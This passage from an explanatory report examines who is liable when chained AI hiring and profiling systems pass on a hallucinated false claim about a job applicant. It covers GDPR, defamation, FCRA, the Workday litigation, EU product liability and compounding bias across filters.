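Unlearning also assumes that the model learned the false claim. Jansen points out that a hallucination is new information and not a copy of a mistake in the training data. In that case there may be no stored fact to remove, and even a retrained model could invent something similar.

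A developer can at least measure how often the falsehood appears. If 300 independent answers are all free of it, the true rate for questions of that kind is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence). The test has to cover different languages and wordings, because a clean result for "Who is Rosa?" is weak evidence of how the model will answer "Are there any concerns about hiring Rosa?" Someone should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

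### Finding everyone who received it

Vendor A can't notify recipients it doesn't know about. Hochschule Pforzheim's *GDPR Requirements*, a German university's guide, concludes that a company needs to log changes to personal data, keep a list of recipients and have a way to reach each one. Vendor A can draw up the list by following its provenance records forwards from the false sentence (the details are invented):

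| Date | What Vendor A sent | Recipient | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Full profile | Vendor B | Score Rosa again and tell the employer |
| 19 March | Full profile | A second employer | Replace the profile and reconsider her |
| 2 April | One-line summary | A recruitment agency | Replace the summary and tell its clients |

Each notice should contain the trace identifier, the old and new wording, and a request for confirmation. Vendor A's list covers only the companies it dealt with directly, so each of those companies has to send the notice to its own recipients. If each company passes the notice on 90% of the time, the notice gets through four handovers only about 66% of the time. Vendor A should therefore ask for confirmation from the end of the chain, not just from Vendor B.

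In an open chain, nobody has such a list. A website's server log may show that a company's crawler fetched a page, but not what the company's systems later wrote or about whom. When Ars Technica withdrew its article about Shambaugh, it could correct its own page but couldn't contact every system that had read the old one. When a controller must erase data it has published, Article 17 requires it to take "reasonable steps" to inform other controllers, but it has no way to inform those it can't identify.

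A downstream company could do more here than the website. If Vendor B saves the address of each page it uses and fetches the page again before every decision, it will find corrections even if nobody notifies it. This doesn't work for a copy with no recorded origin, because Vendor B has no page to check.

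## Claims for compensation when several companies share the cause

Even after her profile is corrected, Rosa needs what Hopkins and colleagues call reparation to make up for the months she spent looking for other work. Suppose the job would have paid her €12,000 more than she earned in that time (this and her other sums are invented). To recover any of it, she generally has to prove that the company she is suing owed her a duty, that it was at fault or supplied something defective, that this caused her loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind.

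### What Rosa would have to prove

Duty is a problem because Rosa has no contract with either vendor. A careless driver owes compensation to a pedestrian he has never met, but many legal systems make it much harder to claim when the victim has lost only money. Such a victim usually needs a contract, a statute or some special relationship with the company.

Fault is hard to prove when several companies share the cause, because each can defend its own part. Vendor A might show that its system makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced, and argue that using it was therefore careful. Vendor B might argue that it only scored the text it received, and the employer might argue that it bought two reputable products.

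The replay of Rosa's case helps show that the false sentence caused her to fail, provided that Vendor B still has the old model. She would have had roughly an 84% chance of passing without that sentence, well above the 50% that most civil claims have to exceed.

Rosa's loss is hard to prove because a score above 60 would have got her only an interview. If the employer interviewed five equally good candidates, she had a one-in-five chance of getting the job and can't show that she would probably have been hired. Some courts compensate people for losing a chance. In the English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager was choosing 12 of 50 finalists for acting jobs and gave one of them too little notice of her interview. She won £100, although nobody could know whether he would have chosen her. She had a contract with him, however, and Rosa has no such contract. By the same reasoning,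 Rosa's claim would be worth a fifth of €12,000, or €2,400, and finding out which vendor did what could easily cost more than that in legal fees.

### Mobley v. Workday

Small claims like this are more practical when many people bring them together. The leading American attempt is *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2023 discrimination suit against a company whose software employers use to process job applications. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) calls it the first proposed class action to target AI screening broadly. Experts think such suits are rare partly because applicants often don't know an employer used AI.

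In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday replied that it only sells software and that the discrimination statutes bind employers.

Those statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held in July 2024 that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet is not involved in deciding whom to hire.

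Her best argument was a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. The employers lack intent, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. In Mobley's case, she found that he had not adequately alleged intent, so his surviving claims are for *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group whatever its purpose.

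In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed provisionally as a *collective*, a group that people join by opting in. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied since September 2020. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the only effect was that possible members would receive notice. The judge required little more than plausible allegations, and described the shared injury as having to compete "on unequal footing", which is easier to show than a lost job.

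Finding the members was difficult. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* accepted that revealing Workday's customer list might harm the company, and proposed that applicants type in employers' names themselves. Applicants had no record of which employers had used Workday's AI, so they had to remember where they had applied over about five years.

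On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even when the applicants and jobs were outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law an agent is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is also liable. This could matter a good deal in a chain, because a vendor's first defence is often that the employer made the decision. The judge also let a plaintiff argue that the software picks up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a late claim about Asian American applicants.

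The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a ruling that attorney–client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the court may never see the tests most likely to show whether the tools disadvantage anyone.

On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of those who joined. The three features at issue came from two companies, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of these features as from nearly 500 that had not.

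That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications fail with or without AI. A useful one would have to compare the rejection rates of similar applicants at both groups of employers. But Workday has a point about causation. It says the plaintiffs' own expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone, and the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true when it ruled that Workday can be an agent. Courts also disagree on whether job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't, but Judge Lin held that they can, and in July she refused to send the question to the appeals court in the middle of the case.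 Private suits now matter more because an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to end disparate-impact inquiries, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

Even a complete win for Mobley would help Rosa only indirectly. A false dismissal is not a protected trait, so she has no obvious discrimination claim. If courts extended the agency reasoning to employers' other duties, it would fit Vendor B fairly well. Vendor A would argue that it only describes applicants and does not reject them.

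### Suing over the false sentence

Defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation, even if they have no contract with whoever made the statement. One advantage for Rosa is that US courts have traditionally presumed harm when someone falsely accuses a person of misconduct at work.

However, the statement counts as published only if somebody other than Rosa received and understood it. If only Vendor B's software processed the profile, Vendor A could argue that nobody ever thought less of her. Defamation law protects her standing with other people, not with a scoring system, so a statement could lose her a job without counting as published, which would be an odd result. The recruiter who opened the profile to review her complaint may satisfy the requirement.

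She must also prove fault. In the US, a private person usually has to show negligence, while a public figure must show *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. It is hard to show that a company knew a statement was false when its model wrote it. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes a "sensational" attempt to do so in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, using incriminating statements that Google's own chatbot allegedly made about the company. Such evidence deserves caution, because a chatbot that invents facts about Starbuck can also invent them about Google.

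In *Walters v. OpenAI*, one of the few American cases to reach judgment, the radio host Mark Walters sued over ChatGPT's answer to a journalist's question about a real lawsuit. The answer contained a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, the journalist had soon found that the claim was untrue, and Walters had proved neither negligence nor any loss. Rosa's case is stronger on most of these points because Vendor A sells its profiles for customers to rely on, Vendor B's system had no source to check, and she lost an interview.

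The Munich ruling against Google is more encouraging for Rosa. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court treated the AI summaries as Google's own words. By the same logic, Vendor A couldn't claim that it had merely passed on what was in the documents. But an injunction like the one in Munich would not compensate Rosa for her lost wages.

If Vendor A is a reporting agency under the FCRA, Rosa has a different claim. The Act blocks many defamation and negligence suits against agencies unless they acted with malice or wilful intent to injure. In exchange, it lets her claim her actual loss for a negligent breach of the Act. For a wilful breach, she can instead claim $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, and the court may add punitive damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged people as possible matches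 for a list that included suspected terrorists. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of the 8,185 class members sue over the false flags, because the bureau had sent only their reports to other businesses. Vendor A sent Rosa's profile, so her position is like theirs. An applicant whose profile contained the same false sentence but was never sent probably could not get damages in federal court.

### Compensation under the GDPR

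In the EU, Rosa's most promising claim is under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. She could argue that Vendor A failed to take reasonable steps to keep her data accurate, and that the employer made an automated decision it had no right to make.

She must prove the breach, the harm and the causal link between them. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in another case involving Österreichische Post, that a breach alone isn't enough, although the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. She doesn't have to prove fault. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the harm.

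Under Article 82(4), when several companies are involved in the same processing and are responsible for the harm, each owes the victim the full amount. Rosa could collect all €2,400 from the employer, which could then recover each vendor's share. If Vendor A had gone bankrupt, the employer, not Rosa, would bear the shortfall.

The difficulty is the phrase "the same processing". Vendor A could argue that writing a profile is one operation and rejecting an applicant is another. Rosa could answer that the three steps took three minutes and served a single purpose. Even if she lost that argument, each company would owe compensation for whatever harm its own breach caused. The false sentence and the automatic cut-off were both necessary for the rejection, so a national court might well decide that each caused all of the harm.

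If Vendor A is only a processor, it is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors or departed from its instructions. An honest misreading may not meet either condition, in which case Rosa would have a claim only against the employer.

### The Product Liability Directive

At first sight, the EU's new Product Liability Directive seems well suited to chains of AI systems. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and each liable company owes the whole amount. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

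The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has made her case plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely, and the court then presumes what she has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

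None of this helps Rosa recover her wages, because the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves trigger liability. A lost job or a refused loan is a purely financial loss.

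The directive would be much more useful to a patient in the hospital chain, where one company's transcription errors spoil another company's sepsis estimates. If late treatment damaged her organs, she could claim against both manufacturers. If Rosa became clinically depressed after the rejection, she could in principle claim for the illness, but she would have to show that the software lacked the *safety* people are entitled to expect, a test poorly suited to a tool that summarises CVs.

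A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to Rosa's problem. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Rosa lost less than some other claimants would have, because the presumption covered only the link between the fault and the output. She would still have had to prove that she missed out on the interview because of the false sentence, and national law would still have decided whether she could be compensated for a lost job.

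National laws vary. Germany's civil code, for example, makes people liable for a false statement of fact that endangers someone's livelihood if they knew or should have known it was false. This rule fits Rosa's case better than the directive does.

### When every system passes its own test

So far there has been a false sentence and a company that wrote it. A chain can also treat people unfairly when no single system looks faulty. A guideline that US agencies adopted in 1978 treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the best-performing group's rate as evidence of a discriminatory effect. Suppose an employer uses two vendors' filters, one after the other, on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups:

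| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the first filter | 600 | 510 | 0.85 |
| Also pass the second filter | 360 | 260 | 0.72 |

The second filter also passes 60% of one group and 51% of the other, so each vendor can show a ratio of 0.85. Together the filters pass 36% of the first group and 26% of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.72 because the two ratios multiply. To keep the combined ratio at 0.8, each filter would need a ratio of about 0.89 if there were two filters, and about 0.93 if there were three.

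This assumes that the filters work independently. If both rejected exactly the same people, the ratio would stay at 0.85. A vendor can't tell whether the filters' rejections overlap by testing only its own product, so somebody has to test the filters together on the same applicants.

The guideline starts with the overall result, so the employer falls short even though both vendors passed. But a claimant must normally identify which practice causes the disparity, unless the steps can't be separated for analysis, and here they can. Her best reply is that the four-fifths figure is only a rule of thumb. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 60% to 51% less than once in 10,000 tries, so she could challenge each filter on its own.

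Compensation is harder still. Equal pass rates would have let through another 100 people from Group 2, but the filters rejected 740, and nobody can tell which 100 would have passed. Each rejected person has about a 14% chance of being one of them, far below the "more likely than not" standard. A court could order the employer to change its process but be unable to say whom the employer should pay.

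de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, prove the general point for lending, that local checks don't guarantee an acceptable overall result. In their counterexample, each component estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

Suppose the pass mark is 0.35 and the score is the estimate minus 0.3 (the caution setting) times the uncertainty. Two applicants each have an estimate of 0.50, but one has a long credit history (uncertainty 0.30) and the other a short one (0.65). The first scores 0.41 and passes, while the second scores 0.305 and fails. The local check tests only whether people with the same score get the same decision, and every component complies.

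The researchers, from the bank Santander's AI lab, then simulated 200 such components that grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41 without any breach of the local check. When a monitor tracked the overall gap and restricted the components, the gap stayed at 0.052. The monitor was idealised, with direct access to the gap, and the researchers don't present the figures as estimates of real lending.

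The simulation's local check is also very weak. Comparing approval rates by group within each component would probably have exposed the problem. The two filters above pass that kind of comparison, so their arithmetic is the better argument for testing whole chains.

### Who should pay?

Lawmakers could allocate the cost in at least three ways.

*The deciding organisation pays first and recovers from its vendors.* Rosa knows who rejected her, so she can claim without tracing the cause. The employer chose the vendors and can bargain with them before anything goes wrong. Lawyers at Duane Morris already advise employers, in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, to review vendors' indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) and their own audit rights. The best objection is that a small employer may have to accept whatever contract it is offered. If Vendor A limits its liability to the €5 it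 charged for the profile, the employer pays €2,400 and recovers €5, and Vendor A has little reason to improve its system.

*Every responsible company owes the whole sum*, as under Article 82(4). This protects Rosa if one of the companies goes bankrupt or if all three blame one another. But it can also leave whichever company has the most money to pay. Vendor B might pay €2,400 for a sentence it did not write and could not check, then have to seek the money from Vendor A. Rosa must still show that each company she sues is responsible.

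*Whoever failed to keep records is liable.* This rule would make deleting evidence more expensive for Vendor A than keeping it. The Product Liability Directive already contains a similar rule, a presumption against companies that don't disclose evidence. However, a company with poor records may not have caused the harm. If Vendor B lost its logs in a server failure, it might pay for Vendor A's mistake. Companies might also hoard personal data for years to avoid liability.

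| What happens to Rosa's €2,400 | Vendor A kept its records | Vendor A deleted its records | Vendor A is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer pays first | Employer pays, then recovers what the contract allows | Employer pays, and may be unable to prove its claim against Vendor A | Employer pays and bears the loss |
| Every responsible company owes it all | Rosa collects from any of them | Rosa collects if she can still prove who was responsible | Rosa collects from the others |
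| Whoever lacks records is liable | Rosa must prove her case in the ordinary way | Vendor A pays | Rosa may get nothing |

The rule about records works badly as Rosa's only protection, because it gives her no extra help against a company that keeps records of its mistakes. It would work better in claims between the companies. The employer would pay Rosa first, and when it sought the money from the vendors, a court would presume that any company that had deleted its records too early was to blame. Lawmakers would also have to stop vendors from capping their liability at a trivial sum.

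Joint liability does not help in the case of the two filters, because neither vendor is responsible, and a rule about records does not help when both vendors have kept perfect ones. Making the employer liable for the overall result at least gives the rejected applicants someone to claim against. The employer could fairly object that it is being asked to insure against bad luck, but it is the only one of the three companies that can see how many people pass both filters.
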